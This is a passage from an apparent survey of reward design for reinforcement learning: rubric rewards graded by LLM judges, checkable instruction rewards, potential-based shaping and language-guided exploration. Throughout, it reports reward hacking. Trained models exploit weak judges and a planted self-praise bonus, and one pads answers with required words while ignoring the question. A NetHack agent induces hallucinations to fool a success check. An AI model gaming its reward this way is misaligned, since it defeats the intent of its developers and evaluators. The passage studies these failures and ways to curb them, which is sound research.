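
Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training on the judge's overall marks from 1 to 10 gave a score of 23.9 per cent, or 31.7 per cent if the judge could see a reference answer. Training on rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers raised the score to 35.9 per cent. Rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8 per cent), while model-written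 rubrics without reference answers reached 32 per cent. In the rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one mark, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. One generic list of criteria for all prompts worked worse than rubrics tailored to each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the final test in the main comparison, so some of the improvement may come from fitting how that model grades. The relative gain was smaller, up to 7 per cent, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where this can't happen.

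### Instructions that a program can check

For some instructions, a short program can replace the judge by counting words, looking for a keyword or checking that the answer is all in lower case. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two models did over 20 per cent better on IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of checkable instruction, when they had 64 attempts instead of one. The models could already produce correct answers, but not reliably, and *VerIF* gives this as the reason reinforcement learning should help with such instructions.

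Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested how far this training generalises. They wrote 29 new types of instruction for training and 58 others, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, for the benchmark IFBench. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50 per cent on it. The researchers then trained Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the new training types and those from IFEval.

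| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval (types seen in training) | IFBench (new types) | AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward from checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward from checkers and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The training carried over to new types of instruction, but the model still failed more than half of them. Within a familiar type, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than one whose training had included them. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, or better. Training on prompts that combined up to five or six instructions also helped, although the test prompts contained no more than three. Leaving out all training on length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or formatting made almost no difference.

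The values in the last column fell because the checkers reward only the added constraints. One prompt asked for the best price for a flower shop's plants, with several constraints such as using the word "interview" at least five times. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the price. Its reward was correct for the constraints, so more accurate checkers would not have helped.

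Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a general reward model. An answer that earns a positive reward from the checkers gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above a threshold, and loses 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the general quality but lost three quarters of the improvement on new instruction types. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that using checkable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open questions did better than using either type alone.

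### When the judge is wrong

A judge can wrongly mark a rubric criterion as met, just as the robot reward models can score a failure as a success, and every answer a language model writes during training is another chance to find such an error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

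With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

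It is hard to tell from such runs which of a judge's biases caused the problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. A second judge looked for a feature such as self-praise, and every answer that contained it got an extra 0.5 points. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. With normal training, the policy's score on HealthBench rose from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Half a point is a large bonus, so the experiment shows how hacking develops but not how often ordinary judges cause it.

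### When the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't correct for criteria that are missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their starting model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges from the same panel without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

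The content of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 per cent concerned errors or things to avoid. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. Negative criteria are harder to write than positive ones, because nobody can list every false statement that an answer about burns might make. This evidence is correlational, however, and the researchers haven't yet tested whether rubrics with more negative criteria would prevent the decline.

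### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Using a strong judge is the obvious remedy for judging errors, but it has to mark every answer at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the cheap GPT-4o-mini and changed the rubric instead. At each step, they left out a random part of every prompt's criteria:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

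Here *m<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if criterion *j* stays and 0 if it drops out. All answers in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards are comparable. A model that starts every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" earns nothing for it in steps where that criterion drops out, but an answer that is better in many respects usually still scores higher.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark its answers on separate benchmarks. With the full medical rubrics, the training judge's score for these answers rose to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 and then fell.

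| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Leaving out similar criteria together helped more, because a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can still reward the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most had the opposite effect, lowering the medical score late in training to 27. Each figure comes from a single training run.

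Since the best scores are so close, stopping training at the right time would achieve much of the same benefit. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns the rubrics' criteria during training, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

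These methods do not change the rubric's text. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training, and this repair could be combined with dropout.

### What one number leaves out

The three criteria for the burn question allow eight patterns of verdicts but only seven different rewards. An answer that meets only the criterion on cooling the burn scores 0.5, as does an answer that meets only the other two. With 20 equally weighted criteria, there are over a million patterns but only 21 rewards. Training can't distinguish between answers with the same reward, although the person who wrote the rubric might consider one of them dangerous.

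This happens because a weighted sum lets minor virtues make up for a serious fault. Mu and colleagues' classes reduce the problem for refusals, since an answer with forbidden content is unacceptable however politely it is phrased. A rubric could do the same by giving zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, but then a single wrong verdict on such a criterion would decide the whole reward.

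The number also doesn't show which part of the answer was wrong. GRPO applies the same *A<sub>i</sub>* to every token in an answer, so in the group with one copy of answer B, the correct advice about running water in answer A becomes less probable along with the rest of that answer. Training can separate good sentences from bad ones only through comparisons across many groups.

Much of the lost information is available during training. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments wrote an explanation for every verdict, but the reward used only the yes or no. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) places training methods on a scale by how much of this text they keep, from methods that reduce a judgement to a single number to methods that train on the critique itself.

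## Hints turned into extra reward

A rubric or a reward program defines what counts as a good result. A hint like "climb the ladder" should help the agent succeed sooner without changing that definition. One way to use a hint is reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for doing what the hint suggests. But the agent may then learn to collect the extra reward instead of completing the task, like the robot that earned more by touching the mug than by delivering it.

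### A bonus for being on the ladder

Suppose a game character stands at the foot of a ladder with three rungs. The goal is at the top, and reaching it pays 1 and ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. A designer turns the hint into a bonus of 0.2 for every step the character spends on the ladder. A character that stays there forever collects

$$0.2 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 + 0.9^2 \cdot 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2$$

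A character that spends *n* steps on the ladder and then reaches the goal collects

$$0.2\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} + 0.9^n = 2 - 0.9^n$$

Climbing straight up takes three steps on the ladder and gives a return of 1.27. Each extra step spent on the ladder raises the return, so the best policy is never to finish. The hint was correct, since the ladder leads to the goal. A bonus below 0.1 would have avoided this problem, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the limit drops to 0.01.

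In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 university slides on reward shaping). They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns

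$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward by moving to a better state and loses it again by moving back. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the attempt never ends, the last term shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If it does end, the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this condition comes from later work, not the 1999 theorem. In both cases, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. Subtracting the same number from all returns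 doesn't change their order, so the best policy stays the best.

On the ladder, let the potential be 0 on the floor, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the three rungs, and 0 once the game is over. The three steps up earn 0.18, 0.16 and 0.14, in order. Waiting on the top rung loses 0.06 per step. The last move earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.6 because the potential drops to 0.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.2 per step on the ladder | With potential-based reward |
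|---|---|---|---|
| Climb straight to the goal | 0.73 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Spend 20 steps on the ladder, then reach the goal | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Stay on the ladder forever | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The potential-based returns exactly equal the original ones because the starting potential is 0. The agent still benefits because it now receives a reward on its first step and can start learning before it reaches the goal by chance.

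Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other form of extra reward for transitions can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment that rules this out.

The ideal potential for each state is the return that the best policy can still collect from it. An agent that knew this return would have little left to learn, but a hint provides a rough estimate. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as adding that potential to the agent's initial value estimates. The result applies to agents that store a separate value for each state and action. For these agents, a wrong hint is a bad initial estimate that experience can correct.

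The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards, but it was much less sensitive to changes in the size of the extra reward.

### Rewards for completed instructions

In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave an agent a list of instructions for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first room alone has 21 instructions, from "Climb down the ladder" to "Go to the right room", and the game gives no reward until the player completes the ninth, "Get the key". A standard algorithm scored 0 after more than 200 million frames.

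The researchers first played through the game and collected 15,000 frames, and a program labelled each frame with the instructions it satisfied. They then trained two networks on this data, one that converts pairs of successive frames into vectors and one that converts sentences into vectors. If the dot product of the two vectors is positive, the system treats the instruction as completed. During reinforcement learning, the agent sees the current instruction, earns a small reward for completing it and moves on to the next.

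After 10 million frames this agent scored 500 points, compared with 76 for the best of seven published algorithms. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with a top score of 2,500 on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their agent was given 60 instructions that walked it through eight rooms. Another agent, which had no instructions but received a bonus for novelty, had already scored 6,600, though it took 100 million frames.

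Each instruction gives a reward only once, so the agent can't get more by staying on a ladder. The reward still isn't potential-based, because it is never subtracted later. If a shortcut skipped five instructions, the agent might take the longer route to get the five extra rewards.

A preliminary experiment in *Breakout* had the same flaw as the ladder bonus. The researchers used a program instead of language to reward the agent whenever the paddle was under the ball and penalise it for losing a life. Early on, the agent scored more than three times as much as one without the extra rewards. This advantage had disappeared by 36,000 rounds of training, and by 100,000 the agent was worse than the ordinary one. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this partly to the later stages, where the ball moves faster than the paddle and staying under the ball is no longer a good strategy.

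### LEARN

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) combines free-form sentences with potentials. Its method, LEARN, was also tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it needs neither a list of instructions nor a program that labels frames.

They cut 20 recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips. For each clip, three crowdworkers wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play the same way. After removing obviously careless answers, the researchers had 6,870 descriptions, many still rough, such as "ladder dwon and running this away".

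The classifier receives a sentence and a list of 18 numbers, one for each possible action, giving the share of time steps on which the player used that action. It receives no images of the screen. A positive example pairs a clip's own sentence with the actions from a random stretch of that clip. For negative examples, the researchers paired the actions with someone else's sentence, or the sentence with random numbers. They trained the classifier on 160,000 such pairs to output the probability *p<sub>R</sub>* that the actions and sentence are related and the probability *p<sub>U</sub>* that they are not.

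During reinforcement learning, the system computes the action shares *f<sub>t</sub>* from everything the agent has done so far in the episode. The potential and the extra reward are

$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t), \qquad R_{\text{lang}}(f_t) = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

If the agent is told to climb down and its latest action raises *p<sub>R</sub>* from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward is 0.196. The system multiplies this by a weight λ and adds the result to the game reward. The researchers chose λ for each task using the other tasks.

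Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a fixed start, a fixed goal and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Crowdworkers wrote three descriptions of each task, and the researchers trained ten agents with each description. After 500,000 steps, agents with language had completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. The researchers report a gain of 60 per cent, but these averages give 69 per cent. Agents with language learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and significantly more slowly on one. Their final policies were significantly better on eight tasks and not clearly different on the other seven.

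The classifier's outputs help to explain both results. For "climb down the ladder", the reward was barely correlated with pressing down (0.07) but strongly negatively correlated with the other common actions (around −0.6), so the hint worked mainly by discouraging irrelevant actions. In the task where language did harm, one description was "Jump once then down", and the reward was more correlated with moving left (0.51) than with jumping (0.07). Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people call all of these "jump", so the classifier had little chance to learn which button the word meant. The action shares also omit the order of actions, so the classifier cannot distinguish "jump, then down" from "down, then jump".

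### Whether LEARN meets the theorem's conditions

A potential has to be a function of the state, but LEARN's depends on past actions, so two agents in the same position can have different potentials if they took different routes. Goyal and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by adding a count of each action to the state, which makes the potential a function of the state. The counts don't affect the game or its reward, so the best policy for the original game is still a best policy for the enlarged one. According to Bahrpeyma's review, this kind of argument holds when the potential uses a summary of the past that can be updated step by step, as action counts can.

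The guarantee can fail at the end of an episode, because the proof doesn't require the final potential to be zero and LEARN's formula allows any value between −1 and 1. The agent therefore keeps an extra reward of λγ<sup>T</sup>φ(*f<sub>T</sub>*) when the episode ends. Suppose that λ is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the final potential is 0.9 in two attempts. An agent that dies after 20 steps keeps 0.74. An agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps earns 0.37 for the goal and keeps 0.33, or 0.70 in total, so the failed attempt scores higher. In the experiments, however, none of the final policies was significantly worse than those trained without language. Setting the potential to zero on the last step would restore the guarantee.

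The slower learning on one task doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the policy that is best in the end.

### From actions to pixels

A classifier given only button presses can't distinguish pressing down on a ladder from pressing down in an empty corridor. It also needs a short list of possible actions, but a robot arm moves continuously. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) therefore compares the sentence with video from three cameras.

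The experiments used 13 tasks from Meta-World, such as turning a tap or closing a window, with extra objects placed on the table. The training data paired videos of 1,300 arrangements with matching and mismatched descriptions, drawn from 520 written by crowdworkers. A mismatched description usually referred to another object in the same scene, so the network couldn't succeed just by checking whether the named object was present. Given the first *l* frames of a video with *L* frames, the network learned to predict *l*/*L* if the description matched and −*l*/*L* if it did not. This prediction serves as the potential, which starts near zero and moves towards 1 or −1 as the network sees more frames.

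The researchers tested policy learning on 16 new arrangements of the same 13 tasks, chosen because a hand-designed reward clearly helped in them. Adding the language reward to a plain success signal significantly improved learning. Adding it to the hand-designed reward raised the average number of successful episodes from 79 to 127. An extra reward can therefore help even when a task already has detailed rewards. It may have helped here because the hand-designed rewards were badly tuned.

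Several variants show which information the network used. The gain disappeared when the network ignored the order of the video frames (78 episodes), since an unordered set of frames doesn't show which way the arm is moving. It did slightly better when it ignored the order of the words (138). A few words like "green" and "button" were enough to identify the right task among the 13 familiar ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about sentences whose structure matters. Like LEARN, PixL2R bases its potential on the episode so far, and Goyal and colleagues don't mention setting it to zero at the end.

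### Potentials from vision-language models

LEARN and PixL2R need descriptions from the environment in which the agent will learn. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, replace them with a pretrained vision-language model and one sentence about the goal, such as "Open a drawer." Their method, VLM-PBRS, works as follows:

1. The robot explores for a while without guidance, and the program saves images of what happens.
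2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images and asks the vision-language model which image is closer to the goal.
3. A small network learns a score *r*(*s*) that predicts these choices, as the reward models for chatbots do.
4. The program turns the score into a potential, recalculates the extra reward of all stored experience, and continues training the policy.

The potential is

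$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal} \\ 0.9\,\sigma(r(s)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. This satisfies the condition that LEARN left open. The factor 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal always brings a net gain.

Because a wrong potential shouldn't change the best policy, Müller and Kudenko could use small models that run on a single graphics card. They measured how often these models ordered two images correctly, using 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the image in the same position would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

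| Task | Environment | Correct answers | Learning compared with goal reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | Franka Kitchen | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | Franka Kitchen | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip the light switch | Franka Kitchen | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | Meta-World | 59.4% | Faster, and better than with a hand-designed reward |
| Open a window | Meta-World | 54.7% | Faster |
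| Open a door | Meta-World | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | Meta-World | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

In Meta-World, the model chose the second image in more than 80 per cent of comparisons, whatever the images showed. The researchers also tried RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns from the same kind of comparisons but adds the score directly to the goal reward. It helped about as much with the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning to press the button, turn on the burner and flip the switch. Adding the score directly made its errors part of what the agent was trying to achieve. With a potential, the agent gets extra reward for entering a wrongly favoured state but loses it on leaving. Such states did much more harm in the earlier experiments with image-text scores, where agents could keep the reward from false positives.

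### When the model's judgement is wrong

To test how much accuracy matters, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the right answer but gave a wrong one at a fixed rate. They trained 20 agents on the door task at each rate. More accurate answers led to faster learning, with clear gains at 60 per cent accuracy and above. Below 50 per cent, the potential tended to lead agents away from the door, and they did worse at first than with the goal reward alone. They still learned to open the door, even when every answer was wrong.

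More surprisingly, the agents with wrong answers also ended up performing better than those trained on the goal reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential, even a misleading one, may make the agent explore more. If entirely wrong answers can help, the table's small gains on the door and drawer tasks don't show that the vision-language model contributed any knowledge. The agents trained on the goal reward alone also stored five times as much past experience for reuse, so the two groups differed in more than the extra reward. A potential with random values would be a better comparison.

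The potential also changes during training, whereas the 1999 theorem assumes it is fixed. Later theory covers changing potentials if each step uses the version current at that time. Müller and Kudenko instead recalculate all stored rewards with the newest version. According to Bahrpeyma, each version then satisfies the original theorem, but the agent faces a series of slightly different learning problems, and the theorem doesn't establish how well the agent copes with them.

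Pretrained models can judge progress far more reliably in some other settings. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models records of two unfinished attempts at the same household task or science experiment, in the simulated environments ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. In 92.5 per cent of cases, the models picked the attempt that had got further. The researchers also drew up lists of milestones, each based on the task description and one successful attempt. The models placed attempts correctly on these lists in 74.7 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent by chance.

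Zhao and colleagues use the milestone an agent has reached as the potential. They report that language agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for the outcome, in every configuration they tried. But their method loses the guarantee. It computes the extra reward with the discount factor γ but adds up the rewards with a smaller one, γρ, so that early progress counts for more. The terms therefore no longer cancel when ρ is below 1.

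On the ladder, the agent gains 0.18 for stepping onto the lowest rung and loses 0.2 for stepping off. Discounted by a factor of 0.9, the loss is also 0.18, so the round trip earns nothing. With ρ at 0.5, the agent discounts the loss by a factor of 0.45, so it counts for only 0.09. Each round trip then earns a net 0.09, which again gives the agent a reason to stay near the ladder, although finishing still earns more in this example.

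## Language that guides exploration and supplies knowledge of the world

The potentials on the ladder worked because the designer knew that the goal was at the top. If nobody can offer such a hint and the task's reward is sparse, the agent needs some other reason to prefer one action to another. Researchers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience instead of the task. The usual kind is a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In a small world, a program can count the visits *N*(*s*) to each state and pay

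$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

In a large world almost no state occurs twice, so counting visits to each state doesn't work. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) uses two neural networks instead. The first has random weights that never change and converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent meets. The agent gets the prediction error as a bonus reward, which shrinks as an observation becomes familiar. With this bonus, an agent beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations.

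### When every new picture counts as a discovery

An agent that receives a novelty bonus can get stuck watching anything that keeps changing. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which an agent in a maze could switch a television to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents reached the goal consistently after very long training.

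The same thing happened by accident in the game *Pokémon Red*, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*. A developer rewarded an agent for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room quickly, then stayed in a corner of the starting town where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. Raising the threshold for counting a screen as new solved the problem in this case.

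Captions offer a more general solution, because people describe many different pictures in the same words. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* that a person would call any pattern of static "a TV with no signal". If the pattern changes at every step and the program counts pictures, the hundredth look still earns a bonus of 1. Counting captions instead reduces that bonus to 0.1, so the agent does better by leaving.

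### Novelty measured on captions

Tam and colleagues changed the embedding used in an existing method, which stores an embedding of every observation in an episode and gives a larger bonus the further a new embedding lies from its nearest neighbours. One version embedded captions produced by the simulator. Another embedded the camera image with a pretrained encoder such as CLIP's, so it needed no captions from the environment. In both versions, language affected only the bonus, and the policy never received the captions.

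They first tested the method in a simulated town of 270 by 270 metres, where the bonus was the agents' only reward. Agents with caption embeddings covered up to three times as much area as agents with ordinary visual features, and those with the pretrained image encoder covered twice as much. In a house full of everyday objects, both versions improved sample efficiency by 50 to 70 per cent when agents learned to lift and place objects. The gain was 18 to 38 per cent for finding a hidden toy.

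Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, used the messages that many games already display, such as "You kill the minotaur!". One of their methods, L-NovelD, adds a bonus for moving from a familiar message to a less familiar one:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \max\big(\nu(\ell_t) - \alpha\,\nu(\ell_{t-1}),\, 0\big) \cdot \mathbf{1}[\ell_t \text{ is new in this episode}]$$

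Here ν is the novelty of a message, measured with the two-network method, and α sets how much the previous message counts. The other method, L-AMIGo, trains a teacher network to choose messages as goals for the agent. The teacher earns reward when the agent reaches the goal after more than a set number of steps, and loses reward if the agent reaches it sooner or not at all. Each time the agent completes ten goals in a row, the required number of steps goes up by one. In a task that required killing a minotaur with a magic wand, the teacher proposed throwing stones at it for a time before proposing the wand.

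Across 13 tasks in the grid worlds MiniGrid and MiniHack, L-AMIGo did 47 per cent better than the same method with coordinates as goals, and L-NovelD did 85 per cent better than the original NovelD. The advantage generally grew with the size of the world, since a bigger maze has many more states but hardly any more messages. Giving a fixed reward for every message failed. MiniGrid has 652 possible messages, and a typical task requires only 6 to 12 of them.

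Two control experiments help show what language contributes. Mu and colleagues replaced every message with an arbitrary number, which hides the resemblance between "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door". L-NovelD did about as well as before, and L-AMIGo lost some of its advantage but remained competitive. Tam and colleagues instead gave the same caption to images that merely looked alike, while keeping each caption about as common as before. Agents with these captions learned the lifting task faster than agents with a visual bonus, but failed at placing and finding objects. Most of the benefit therefore comes from how language groups states, and less comes from how the captions are worded.

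Language loses this advantage when the agent is a language model. Yang and colleagues note that such an agent can increase a bonus for unusual wording by writing incoherent text, which has the same effect as the static on the television.

### Goals proposed by a language model

A state can be new even by its caption and still be pointless. In a game where the agent can try to drink a tree, a novelty bonus gives it a reason to do so. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, use a language model to direct the agent towards things a person might plausibly want to do. Their method, ELLM, has four steps:

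1. A captioner describes what the agent sees, and the language model receives this description with a list of available actions.
2. The model suggests goals, such as chopping a nearby tree. The program removes any that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
3. The agent acts, and a second captioner describes what happened.
4. The program compares this description with each goal and rewards a close match.

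With *c* for the description, *g<sub>i</sub>* for the goals and *E* for a sentence encoder, the reward is

$$r^{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} \max_i \cos\big(E(c), E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The main test was the survival game Crafter. Agents trained with ELLM alone unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than 3 for agents trained with novelty bonuses and 9 for agents rewarded for exactly the right goals. Du and colleagues had replaced the game's all-purpose "do" action with specific verb-noun pairs, including useless ones like "eat zombie", so common sense could help more than in the original game.

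About 65 per cent of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable. Another 14 per cent didn't fit the agent's situation, but these made up only 1 per cent of the goals it was rewarded for, because it usually couldn't achieve them. Goals that defied common sense were a bigger problem, making up 16 per cent of suggestions and 32 per cent of rewarded goals. The model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no incentive to learn this important skill.

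Results in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies a room, also depended on how well the model could identify where objects belong. In two of four rooms, it identified more than 85 per cent of the correct places, and the robots there tidied far more successfully during exploration. In the other two, it identified 50 and 67 per cent.

A later approach trains the model on the particular game. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models*, say that models without this training may propose inconsistent or unsuitable goals. They collected preferences between goals from recorded play in Craftax-Classic, a game similar to Crafter, trained a vision-language model on them, and then used it to guide an agent.

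### Motif's rewards from game messages

ELLM has to query the language model on every observation, which is impractical when training takes billions of steps. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) queries the model in advance and trains a small network to reproduce its preferences. It was tested on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels for every game and is hard even for experienced players. NetHack shows short messages on 10 to 20 per cent of screens, which serve as captions.

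1. The researchers collected about 10 million observations from agents at different stages of training and drew 500,000 pairs.
2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, read the two messages in each pair and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither.
3. A small network learned a score *r*<sub>φ</sub> that predicts these choices, in the same way as a chatbot's reward model.
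4. An agent then trained by reinforcement learning on this score, alone or added to the game's reward.

Before step 4, the program adjusts the score:

$$r^{\text{int}}(\ell) = \mathbf{1}[r_\phi(\ell) \ge \epsilon]\, \frac{r_\phi(\ell)}{N(\ell)^3}$$

The threshold ε is the median score, so the less preferred half of the messages gives no reward. *N*(ℓ) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the second "The door opens." gives an eighth of the reward that the first did, and the third gives a twenty-seventh. Without this division, agents got stuck trying to use weapons and armour for which they had no suitable action.

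An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous. The Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the language model rewards events that lead to later success, such as finding a hidden door. The agent would then not have to discover the value of these events by itself, which is close to what an ideal shaping potential achieves.

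The method still used the score. The observations in step 1 came from agents trained to maximise it, and the standard prompt told Llama 2 to prefer agents that did so. Performance was still good without advice about the game in the prompt, but a single sentence of advice improved it considerably.

Changing that sentence also changed how the agent played. Asking it to favour gold led to 106 per cent more gold than the prompt without advice, and asking it to favour combat led to 150 per cent more kills. The combat prompt also made the reward favour attacks on the player's own pet. With the standard prompt, the Motif agent killed its pet 33 per cent of the time, though this varied widely between runs. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99 per cent of the time, because the kill earns points.

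### The hallucinated Oracle

In one of the hardest NetHack tasks, the agent must find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. An agent trained with both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts, but it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees other monsters constantly change form. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it and tried to survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The success check relied on the appearance of neighbouring characters, so the agent received the full reward.

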